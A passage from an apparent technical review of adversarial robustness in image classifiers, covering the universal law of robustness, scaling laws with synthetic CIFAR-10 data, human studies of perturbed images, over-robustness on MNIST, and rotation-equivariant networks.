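The theorem requires that the weights aren't extremely large and that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry or is a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry here means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within a few multiples of L/√d of its mean on almost all inputs.

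The proof starts with a single function, chosen before anyone draws the training set:

1. With d = 3,072 and L = 2, L/√d is 0.036, so the function has almost the same value on nearly every input. If the labels are random signs, it has to be near +1 on some inputs and near −1 on others. The probability that it manages this on one input is at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. The inputs are independent, so the probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
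3. A network with p weights of limited size can compute, up to small differences, only about exp(p) distinct functions, ignoring logarithms. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
4. This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which means that L is at least √(nd/p).

The argument depends on label noise. If each class forms its own cluster, a smooth function with very few weights can be +1 on one cluster and −1 on the other. It needs many weights only if labels vary unpredictably within a cluster, so that it has to memorise them.

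The estimate of nd weights is also nearly the best possible. A function can fit the training data by placing a smooth bump at each input, with a height equal to the label. Storing the n inputs, each with d coordinates, and their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. Random inputs in high dimensions are far apart, so the bumps can be wide and slope gently.

### Orders of magnitude for CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 1.5 × 10⁸. Without constants, logarithms and the factor τ/σ, the law gives:

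| Weights | Example | Smallest slope, √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | One weight per image | 55 |
| 11 million | ResNet-18 | 3.7 |
| 36 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2.1 |
| 154 million | One weight per colour value in the training set | 1 |

By this estimate, a ResNet-18 has over two hundred times as many weights as it needs to fit the labels, but only a fourteenth of what it needs to fit them smoothly. If the noise variance is 0.25 and robust training holds the slope at 1, the formula implies that the squared training error can fall only to about 0.12. Reaching zero would require a slope of about 1.9.

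The estimate is very rough. Photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, and Bubeck and Sellke suggest using an effective dimension instead. If the effective dimension is a hundred times smaller than 3,072, the network needs 1.5 million weights, and a ResNet-18 is large enough.

The omitted constants matter even more. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves a version with explicit constants, in which the lower bound on the slope includes a factor of 1/512. That factor alone reduces the 55 in the first row to about 0.1. The theorem also requires nτ² to be at least 4,096 · log(16/δ), where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 50,000 images and δ = 5%, τ has to be at least 0.69. Since τ can't exceed the noise variance, at least 22% of the labels in a two-class problem would have to be flipped at random. The theorem therefore gives no bound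 for CIFAR-10, and the table only shows how the slope would scale.

### Evidence from later work

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with one set of experiments, in which Mądry and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on MNIST. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million weights. That is closer than the 60,000 that one weight per image would suggest, but the range is wide. The experiments also measured robust test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while the law concerns training error and ℓ2 slope. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. For ImageNet, they predict that good robust models need 10 to 100 billion weights. The billion-parameter networks that Wang described in 2024 are too small to test this.

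Theorists have since extended the law in several directions:

- *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves it for two-layer ReLU networks without any limit on the size of the weights, up to a logarithmic factor. With three layers, some limit is necessary. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network in which one enormous weight selects the right function from a huge built-in list.
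- *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a version for classifiers. It limits the average confidence divided by the Lipschitz constant, which is closer to the distance from the decision boundary than slope alone. Low training error together with a high ratio again takes about nd weights.
- *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the inputs. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), which reviews these results, one of its bounds for arbitrary distributions grows only as n to the power 1/d. For CIFAR-10's n and d this is 1.004, so without isoperimetry, the law may require almost nothing in high dimensions.

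These papers make the law more general as mathematics, but they don't show that image classifiers obey it.

### Whether network size explains the loss of clean accuracy

The law limits how well a smooth network can fit noise in its training labels. Fitting noise doesn't help on new images, so a smooth network with far fewer than nd weights could reach the best possible clean accuracy by learning only the predictable part of the labels. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that stopping training when the training error reaches the noise level would avoid the law, and they connect this to the success of early stopping in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

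The law can explain a loss of clean accuracy if much of what counts as noise is useful. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively interpret σ² as the difficult part of the task, such as unusual images whose labels are correct but don't follow from the other examples. A network that memorises an unusual picture of a cat may recognise a similar one later. If robust training uses the weights needed for this memorisation, clean accuracy falls, and a larger network would restore it.

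The law also concerns the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, whereas robust accuracy depends on the slope near the data. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy labels even when its average squared slope is exponentially small. Such a function is steep only in regions that random inputs almost never reach, but an attacker might reach them.

A network that is too small to be robust should fail on its own training images, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that small networks do so at radii above 2/255. But the wide network of Schmidt and colleagues had enough weights to fit its perturbed training images and still did poorly under attack on the test set. Extra weights could still lead training to a better function among those that fit, but that is a question of generalisation, which the law doesn't cover.

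## More data and compute on CIFAR-10, and images whose correct label changes

Many networks are large enough to fit their perturbed training images but still fail on new perturbed images. Researchers need far more than the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 to test whether more weights or more images would help. They produce the extra images with generators, which are networks that learn from the photographs and make similar pictures.

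### Synthetic training images

The generators are mostly diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Two groups with overlapping members, one led by Rebuffi and one by Gowal, added such pictures to adversarial training in 2021. Wang, Pang and colleagues used a better generator in 2023. RobustBench lists these results for the WideResNet-70-16 at a radius of 8/255:

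| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| With synthetic images (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| With synthetic images (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With images from a better generator (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Both accuracies rise at every step, by about 8 and 13.5 points in total. The groups also changed other parts of training, such as data augmentation, so the synthetic images don't account for all of the improvement.

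A cleaner test appeared in 2025, when Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied only the share of synthetic images. They used a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small patches and relates each patch to all the others. Robust accuracy here is against 40 steps of PGD:

| Synthetic share of training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
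|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

With enough synthetic images, the network gains about 17 points on both measures, and the real photographs become almost unnecessary. Transformers depend more on large training sets than convolutional networks do, so a WideResNet would probably gain less. A normally trained transformer would presumably also gain clean accuracy from the same images. Wu and colleagues don't report results for one, so their experiment doesn't measure the clean-accuracy gap.

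The generator that Wang, Pang and colleagues used was trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, so its images can't contain information about cats or ships that was absent from those photographs. These gains came from information that was already in the training set but that adversarial training alone had not extracted. The earlier shortfall was therefore partly a fault of the training method.

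Synthetic images also reduce the robust generalisation gap without closing it. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) tested the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues on both the training and the test photographs. Under a version of PGD, the network classified 94.69% of the training photographs correctly, but only 73.45% of the test photographs. This 21-point gap is less than half of the roughly 50 points that Schmidt and colleagues found without synthetic images. On clean photographs, the network's accuracy was 99.37% on the training set and 93.26% on the test set.

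### A formula for size, data and image quality

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured how the loss changes with scale. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on synthetic datasets of 5 to 100 million images. Each network was trained on almost every image only once, so training longer meant using more images.

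They made the images with seven generator settings and measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the statistics match. The settings' FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

All the networks trained with TRADES at β = 5 and a radius of 8/255. The loss that the study tracks on test images is also the TRADES loss, so it covers clean and perturbed images together. With the fitted constants, and N for the number of weights, D for the number of training images and F for their FID, the main formula is

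loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + F)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + F)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. Doubling N or D reduces the corresponding term by about 15%. The third term is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and images, and it is higher when the images are worse. The second term is smaller for worse images because the loss levels off sooner, leaving less for additional images to remove.

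Their largest network has 366 million weights and saw 500 million synthetic images with an FID of roughly 1.65. For these values the formula gives 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695, so most of the remaining loss is the floor. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss into robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss

For a loss of 0.695, the formula predicts a robust accuracy of 73.7%. The network's measured accuracy is 73.71% under AutoAttack, and it would usually be about a point higher under the PGD attack used to fit the formula. The prediction is good, given that the network is larger than any of the eight used for the fit.

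The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between weights and images. This matters because an adversarial training update with ten PGD steps takes about nine times as many operations as a normal update. With good synthetic images, the number of weights and the number of images should grow at about the same rate. By that rule, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for its training set.

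### Both accuracies at larger scale

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this advice by training a network with less than a third as many weights on more images, using the same amount of computation. The table compares it with their other networks and with the transformers of Wu and colleagues. Robust accuracy is against AutoAttack at 8/255, and B and L are the smaller and larger transformer:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
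|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang, Pang and colleagues) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8, same computation | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet trained on synthetic images only | 93.27% | 71.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 500 million images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Transformer B, 2,000 epochs | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Transformer L, 2,000 epochs | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Transformer B, 6,000 epochs | 94.92% | 72.52% |
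| Transformer L, 10,000 epochs | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 500 million images used for the WideResNet-94-16 include repeats, because the generators had produced only 300 million different ones. This network's robust accuracy is 2.1 points higher than the WideResNet-82-8's, and its clean accuracy is 0.6 points higher. Among the transformers, a larger network and longer training each raise both accuracies. These results don't suggest that clean accuracy has to fall when scale raises robust accuracy.

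The largest transformer beats the WideResNet-94-16 on both measures, so Bartoldson and colleagues no longer hold the record, although Wu and colleagues compare their result only with older models. If an epoch means the usual 50,000 images, the two networks processed the same number of training images. The MeanSparse version of the WideResNet-94-16 scores higher under AutoAttack, but not under the attack adapted to MeanSparse.

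Part of the transformers' advantage in clean accuracy may come from the setting of β. When Wu and colleagues increased β from 2 to 6 on the smaller transformer, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% and robust accuracy fell from 71.22% to 70.69%. In the sweep by Zhang and colleagues, which used no synthetic images, a higher β always raised robust accuracy. With plentiful data, raising β over this range apparently lowers clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy.

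The transformer's clean accuracy of 95.76% nearly matches the 96.00% that Bunzel uses for a normally trained WideResNet-28-10. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues report 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, and the clean figure is higher than the normal WideResNet-28-10's 80.75%. Robust training can now produce clean accuracies that were typical of normal training a few years ago. This doesn't show that the clean-accuracy gap has closed, because the normal networks are much smaller and were trained without synthetic images.

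### How far the formula can be extended

With perfect images (F = 0) and unlimited weights and data, the formula reduces to its floor of 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 89.8% on the straight line. With the best generator available to Bartoldson and colleagues, robust accuracy would level off at about 84%. They conclude that scale alone can't solve the problem, and that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. That is about 700 million times the computation used for their best network, and would take 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024 about 3,000 years.

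The figure of 10³⁰ operations is very sensitive to the target accuracy. The paper's estimate of human accuracy is 90.46%, above the plateau of 89.8%, so by the published constants no amount of computation would be enough to match it. At 10³⁰ operations the formula gives 88.7%. This close to the plateau, going from 88% to 89% would multiply the computation by more than a thousand.

The predicted plateau depends on the formula used to fit the results, and Bartoldson and colleagues tried three. One is a power law with no floor, so the loss keeps falling indefinitely. For one of their best generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, while the formula above gives 0.61, with a floor of 0.56 for the same images. The line converts these losses into robust accuracies of 88% and 80%. A third formula, with a more complicated term for image quality, puts the plateau for perfect images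 at about 87%. All three fit the measured networks reasonably well but differ by several percentage points outside the measured range.

Converting loss to accuracy is another extrapolation. The line fits networks with robust accuracies up to the low seventies, but it can't hold everywhere, because it gives an accuracy above 100% for any loss below 0.34. The constants also apply only to WideResNets with this training method. They would change with transformers, a different β or a more efficient training method, and nobody has fitted a comparable law to the transformers.

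The formula's loss combines clean and perturbed images, so the formula can't isolate clean accuracy or show whether the clean-accuracy gap would remain at the plateau.

### What people see in the attacked images

A floor on the loss could be a fault of the formula or a property of the task. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions and then the originals, marking each answer as low or high confidence. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also classified the attacked versions.

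The three people recognised about 64% of the attacked images they were shown, on average. If they would also have recognised all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this estimate.

The study classes a smaller share as invalid, 727 images or 7.3% of the test set. It counts an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most participants chose the same wrong class. One picture of a horse, for example, had come to look like a dog. The rest were mostly too unclear to recognise.

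The attack causes only some of the human errors. The participants' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals. If this means percentage points, they recognised about 89% of the originals, which corresponds to 97% accuracy on the full test set. The attack would then reduce human accuracy by 6 to 7 points, compared with 20 points for the network.

This weakens the argument that human vision proves that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues relied on people being unable to notice the perturbations. At 8/255, some perturbations change what people see, so human viewers aren't perfectly robust on CIFAR-10, though they are still far more robust than the network. The network makes 632 errors on clean images, and the attack causes another 1,997. Even if all 727 invalid images are among those 1,997, the remaining 1,270 errors are on images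 that people can still recognise, and they lower robust accuracy by almost 13 points.

The result also supports a doubt about the distances that Yang and colleagues measured between images in the dataset. Even at a radius of 8/255, the ball around a photograph can contain an image that people would put in another class.

The study tested only three people, all from one research group, so its margin of error is wide. They saw the originals after the attacked versions, which may have made the originals easier to classify and exaggerated the drop in accuracy. The study also makes people look too robust in other ways. It assumes they would make no mistakes on the 7,371 images they never saw, and its attack was designed to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people might do more damage.

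The close match between 90.46% for people and 89.8% for the plateau is weak support for either number, because the human figure comes from attacks on one network. People might misread a different share of images if the attacks were made on a more robust network. Gaziv and colleagues, cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on normal ones.

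Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The change favours their network, since they removed only images it had got wrong. Another network might have classified some of those images correctly, and attacks on it might have made different images invalid.

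### Digits that change inside the ball

In the cases just described, the perturbation changes the label people give the image, and the benchmark counts the network's changed answer as an error. The opposite failure is over-robustness, where the network keeps its original answer even though the correct label has changed. Bartoldson and colleagues couldn't detect it, because they showed people only the images the network had got wrong. Tramèr and colleagues looked for it on MNIST, the dataset on which networks withstand the largest perturbations relative to the range of pixel values.

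Their automated attack starts from a test digit and searches the training set for the most similar image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then moves the original as far towards that image as the perturbation set allows. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, it can dim a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and raise the black background from 0 to 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor, under the same limits.

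Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label different from the original one:

| Perturbation | Digits whose label changed for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

A second automated attack could change any pixel by any amount but was designed to change as few pixels as possible. It succeeded on 55% of the digits and typically altered 25 of the 784 pixels.

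An undefended network agreed with the new human label on 33% of the digits that automated attacks had changed at a radius of 0.3. A network adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none of them, although both networks had 99% accuracy on clean digits. The agreement rates come from only about 21 digits, but larger radii and other robust models gave the same pattern. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at a range of radii, and agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than an undefended one.

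The most striking case is a network with certified robustness by Huan Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind TRADES). It is proven to give the original label to at least 87% of test digits under every perturbation up to 0.4. The proof is correct, but it also covers perturbations that change the digit, which make the original label wrong. On the automated attacks at this radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only about 60% of the images. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about as often as a random guess.

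### Why no single radius works

A smaller radius removes this conflict but leaves the model vulnerable to other harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues say a distance measure is aligned with human judgement if every image with the same label as x is closer to x than any image with a different label. The usual norms aren't aligned. In one ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 change of size 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise.

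The smallest change that gives x a new label has size ε*(x). If the norm isn't aligned, some image lies farther than ε*(x) from x but still has the original label. A classifier trained at a radius below ε*(x) may get that image wrong, while one trained at a radius above ε*(x) is over-robust at the image whose label has changed. Better training can't resolve this, because a ball of any fixed size doesn't distinguish changes that alter the label from changes that don't.

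Finding an aligned distance to replace the norm is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because giving each image the label of its nearest neighbour under that distance would classify every image correctly.

How often a perturbation changes an image's correct label depends on the radius. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and one in which 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain. They suspected that CIFAR-10 defences designed for 32/255 were already over-robust. Bartoldson and colleagues found images whose correct label changed even at 8/255, the standard radius, though they were a much smaller share than on MNIST.

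### Whether changed labels lower clean accuracy

The over-robust networks on MNIST still classify 99% of clean digits correctly. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by modifying the weak-feature distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. In their version, one feature is +½ or −½ and defines the correct label. A second feature is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label across all examples. But the people who assemble a dataset remove unusual examples, and in the remaining data the second feature matches the label with probability about 1 − α/2, where α is small.

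An attacker with a radius just above ½ can reverse the first feature and so change the correct label. Reversing the second takes a radius of at least 1. Robust training at a radius of 0.99 therefore favours a classifier that uses only the second feature, whose clean and robust accuracies on this dataset are both about 1 − α/2. The classifier loses very little clean accuracy if α is small, because the test set lacks the inputs that would reveal its mistakes. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a feature of this second kind. It helps to identify an 8 and survives perturbations of 0.4, but people don't use it to read digits.

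If the unusual inputs were added back to the data, the second feature would stop being useful. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting the digits during training. Robustness at large radii became harder to achieve, and the networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, though they still did worse on those digits than an undefended network.

On CIFAR-10, changed labels can reduce clean accuracy more directly. Adversarial training keeps the original labels, so when a perturbation makes a horse look like a dog, the network trains on an apparent dog labeled "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues show an image from the ten-step training attack that people could take for either animal. This mechanism would fit Wang, Ye and colleagues' finding that smaller perturbations for images near the boundary can raise clean accuracy with little effect on robust accuracy. But Bartoldson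 and colleagues call their result preliminary and don't count such images, so the size of the effect is unknown.

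## Networks with built-in symmetries

Group-equivariant networks handle transformations such as rotations through their architecture, whereas adversarial training handles small changes inside an ε-ball. Building rotation equivariance into a network could affect its clean accuracy, its robustness to rotations and its robustness to ℓp perturbations (those limited by a norm such as ℓ∞ or ℓ2). An improvement in one doesn't imply an improvement in the others.

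### A convolution that respects rotations

At each position in the image, an ordinary convolutional layer multiplies the pixel values by its filter's weights and adds up the results. A rotation-equivariant layer does this with four copies of the filter, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

Take a 2 × 2 filter with weights of 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row, which responds strongly to bright pixels above dark ones. Apply it to a patch with 0.9 and 0.8 in the top row and 0.2 and 0.1 in the bottom row, then turn the patch clockwise by 90 degrees and apply it again:

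| Filter turned clockwise by | Weights (top row / bottom row) | Response to the patch | Response to the turned patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 1 / −1, −1 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 90° | −1, 1 / −1, 1 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| 180° | −1, −1 / 1, 1 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| 270° | 1, −1 / 1, −1 | 0.2 | −1.4 |

Turning the patch produces the same four responses, each moved down one row, with the last moving to the top. This is equivariance, which in symbols is

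f(Tx) = T′f(x)

where T turns the input and T′ makes the matching change to the output. On a whole image, T′ also turns the map of positions at which the responses occur. Later layers receive four maps, one per orientation, so turning one of their filters also means moving its weights from each orientation to the next. If the last layer keeps only the largest of the four responses, here 1.4 in both cases, the output is invariant to turns of 90 degrees.

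If a layer's four 2 × 2 filters are rotated copies of one filter, they share four weights instead of having sixteen independent ones. The layer then can't detect bright pixels above dark ones without also detecting the opposite pattern. A fully rotation-invariant network must give the same scores to a 6 and to the 9 it becomes when turned upside down. Adding weights can't correct that mistake while the network remains invariant, because telling a 6 from a 9 depends on orientation.

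Even a correct symmetry can require a larger network. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation*, study networks with one hidden layer of units that compute σ(z) = max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs. One of their target functions is max(|a|, |b|, |a − b|), which stays the same if a and b swap places or both change sign. An ordinary network needs three units for it:

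σ(a) + σ(−b) + σ(b − a)

The network as a whole has the symmetry, but its hidden layer doesn't. If every layer has to respect the symmetry, σ(a) needs the partner σ(−a), and the other units need partners too. The smallest such network has six units:

½ [ σ(a) + σ(−a) + σ(b) + σ(−b) + σ(b − a) + σ(a − b) ]

Chen and colleagues prove that if a network of this kind can represent an invariant function without the layer-by-layer constraint, a constrained network can represent it with at most twice as many units. The larger network can still have fewer parameters, in this example five instead of nine, because its units share weights. The constraint could therefore help a network generalise from a small training set. These results cover only two-layer networks.

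### Clean accuracy and small rotations

*Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) is an early comparison of ordinary and equivariant networks with about the same number of weights. In the table below, the equivariant networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are equivariant to 90-degree rotations and reflections, and those for ImageNet rotate their filters during the convolution. The attack rotates each image by up to 10 degrees. Its success rate is the share of rotations that make a network misclassify an image it otherwise classifies correctly.

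| Dataset | Clean accuracy: ordinary / equivariant | Success rate of rotations: ordinary / equivariant |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.32% / 99.45% | 1.2% / 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% / 93.9% | 77.9% / 52.1% |
| ImageNet | 69.4% / 71.1% | 6.5% / 5.4% |

The equivariant networks have higher clean accuracy on all three datasets, so sharing weights helped them more than it restricted them. Rotations also succeed less often against them, although the architecture does not guarantee equivariance for most of the angles tested. Harmonic networks, which are designed for rotations by any angle, did worse than the ordinary network on MNIST, with rotations succeeding against them 4.8% of the time.

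The large improvement on CIFAR-10 is doubtful. The rotation angle had almost no effect on whether the attack fooled the ordinary network (the correlation was 0.07). Combined rotations and shifts also rarely fooled the network on images of birds. Dumont and colleagues attribute this to features of birds that survive these changes, but a network that labelled nearly every transformed image as a bird would produce the same pattern. The attack would then succeed on the other nine classes, about 90% of the images, which is close to the measured rate of 88.4%. A difference in how the program prepared the transformed images could have caused such mislabelling. Without CIFAR-10, the evidence for greater robustness to rotations is two small improvements.

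A network can also become robust to rotations without a special architecture. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, penalised networks whose output changed under the worst rotation or shift. On CIFAR-10 this removed 20% of the errors under such transformations, and the networks did better than ones with hand-designed equivariance.

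Equivariance gave no significant protection against small changes to individual pixels. Dumont and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by ε in a single step, and DeepFool, which searches for the nearest decision boundary. These attacks fooled almost all the networks completely.

### Pixel perturbations without adversarial training

By contrast, *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) claims that equivariance alone can make a network robust to pixel perturbations. This would avoid adversarial training and the loss of clean accuracy it causes.

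The experiments covered several designs with four or ten layers. The parallel design replaces the first layer with an ordinary branch, a rotation-equivariant branch and, optionally, a third branch that processes the image at several sizes. The next layer receives the features from all the branches, either concatenated or as a weighted sum. The cascaded design applies the same kinds of layer one after another. Another design makes every convolutional layer rotation-equivariant.

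On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the three-branch parallel network was the most robust of the partly equivariant designs. At a radius of 0.01 on CIFAR-100, it classified 29.62% of images correctly under PGD, compared with 2.49% for the ordinary network. The ten-layer fully equivariant network did better still on CIFAR-10. The table compares its accuracy under PGD with that of an ordinary network after adversarial training:

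| Radius | Fully equivariant, no adversarial training | Ordinary, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64.96% | 67.0% |
| 0.02 | 58.87% | 60.4% |
| 0.03 | 52.37% | 54.0% |
| 0.05 | 37.80% | 42.1% |

If these numbers are right, an architecture achieves nearly the same robustness as adversarial training at close to the usual radius of 8/255, where normally trained networks on RobustBench have a robust accuracy of zero. But the attacks are too weak to establish this. FGSM takes only one step, and the paper doesn't give the number or size of the PGD steps. The paper also doesn't use AutoAttack or any attack that works without gradients, so the networks may only appear robust because PGD can't follow their gradients.

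The results on CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and other corruptions, add to the doubt. At a radius of 0.01, average accuracy under attack is 2.95% for the three-branch network, 7.28% for the ordinary network and 13.59% for the two-branch network. It would be strange for the most robust design on clean pictures to be less robust than an undefended network on mildly altered ones.

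Wang and colleagues also show theoretically that the slope of an equivariant network's scores has the same size at an image and at its rotated copies. However, the slope can still be steep at all of them. Averaging an ordinary network's scores over the four rotations can't raise its steepest slope and may lower it, but can also shrink the margin. They also prove that the gradient of the scores changes much less along directions in which the symmetry moves an image than along other directions. Turns of 90 degrees have no such directions because the rotated copies are four separate points, and the symmetry doesn't limit how the gradient changes between them.

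The paper's tables don't include clean accuracy, so they wouldn't show how much of it the equivariant networks gain or lose, even if stronger attacks confirmed the robustness.

### Whether the two kinds of robustness compete

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) argue in *Can we have it all?* that increasing robustness to rotations and shifts reduces robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations, and vice versa. They measure robustness to rotations and shifts by spatial accuracy, which is accuracy on randomly transformed inputs.

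Their theorem uses a variant of the weak-feature distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. The strong feature still equals the label y with probability p. Each of the d weak features has variance 1 and mean 2cy/√d, where c is 1 for some features and −1 for others. A spatial transformation moves the weak features in a circle, as a rotation moves pixels. With a suitable choice of signs for c and p close to one half, the most accurate classifier for untransformed inputs is at least 97% accurate on them but at most 85% accurate on transformed ones.

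The theorem concerns an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 4/√d. If a classifier's robust accuracy is at least 1 − η, then

spatial accuracy ≤ ηp / (1 − p)

When p is close to one half, p/(1 − p) is close to 1, so spatial accuracy and robust accuracy can add up to at most about 100%. A classifier with 97% spatial accuracy can then have at most about 3% robust accuracy.

The attacker can reverse every weak feature, so the same limit applies to clean accuracy, and the tradeoff isn't really between two kinds of robustness. The attacker can also imitate the spatial transformations, because moving the features changes each mean by at most 4/√d. Transformed inputs have the same distribution as one kind of attacked input, so spatial accuracy can't be lower than robust accuracy. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* uses this fact to prove a lower bound on spatial accuracy. If p is 0.95, a classifier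 that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean, spatial and robust accuracy.

Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary and rotation-equivariant networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. As they widened the range of rotations in normal training, the networks changed their predictions less often under rotation but more often under small PGD perturbations. The decision boundary also moved closer to the test images. Equivariant networks showed the same pattern, and they too needed rotated training images to become robust to rotations of any angle.

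For VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, the CIFAR-10 results are as follows. The rotations are random and of any angle, and the PGD radius is 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under rotation | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.89% | 33.99% | 0.05% |
| Normal, rotated images | 85.00% | 83.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 80.08% | 33.07% | 44.88% |
| Adversarial, then normal with rotated images | 85.46% | 83.99% | 0.00% |
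| Adversarial, rotated images | 54.60% | 53.69% | 32.79% |
| CuSP | 64.96% | 61.41% | 36.01% |
| Normal with rotated images, then CuSP | 66.58% | 63.04% | 37.16% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 12.8 points but accuracy under rotation by only 0.9, so there is little rotation accuracy for it to reduce. Adversarial and rotation robustness compete when a network needs both. Training for one and then the other fails because the second stage erases what the network learned in the first. Compared with adversarial training alone, training for both at once lowers clean accuracy by 25.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.1 points.

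The combined task is harder to learn with the same network and training photographs, because the network must correctly classify every rotated copy and every point in the ball around it. Too little data or network capacity could therefore explain much of the loss, even if there is no conflict in the data distribution.

The remedy, CuSP, makes training harder in stages. Whenever the learning rate falls, it widens the range of rotations, from 120 to 150 and then 180 degrees, and raises the perturbation radius, from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255. Compared with training at the full rotation range and radius from the start, CuSP improves clean accuracy by 10.4 points, accuracy under rotation by 7.7 and accuracy under PGD by 3.2, so part of the lost accuracy was due to the training method. Most of the gain in clean accuracy comes from raising the radius gradually, because the same rotation schedule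 with a constant radius of 8/255 reaches only 58.08%.

Even the best version in the table is 13.5 points less accurate on clean images than plain adversarial training. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) also found that its best combined training method did worse than specialised models in nearly every setting. The PGD figures for CuSP may be somewhat too high, since Kamath and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack. On two of the other networks, increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy by less than two points.

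### Inserting constant pixels

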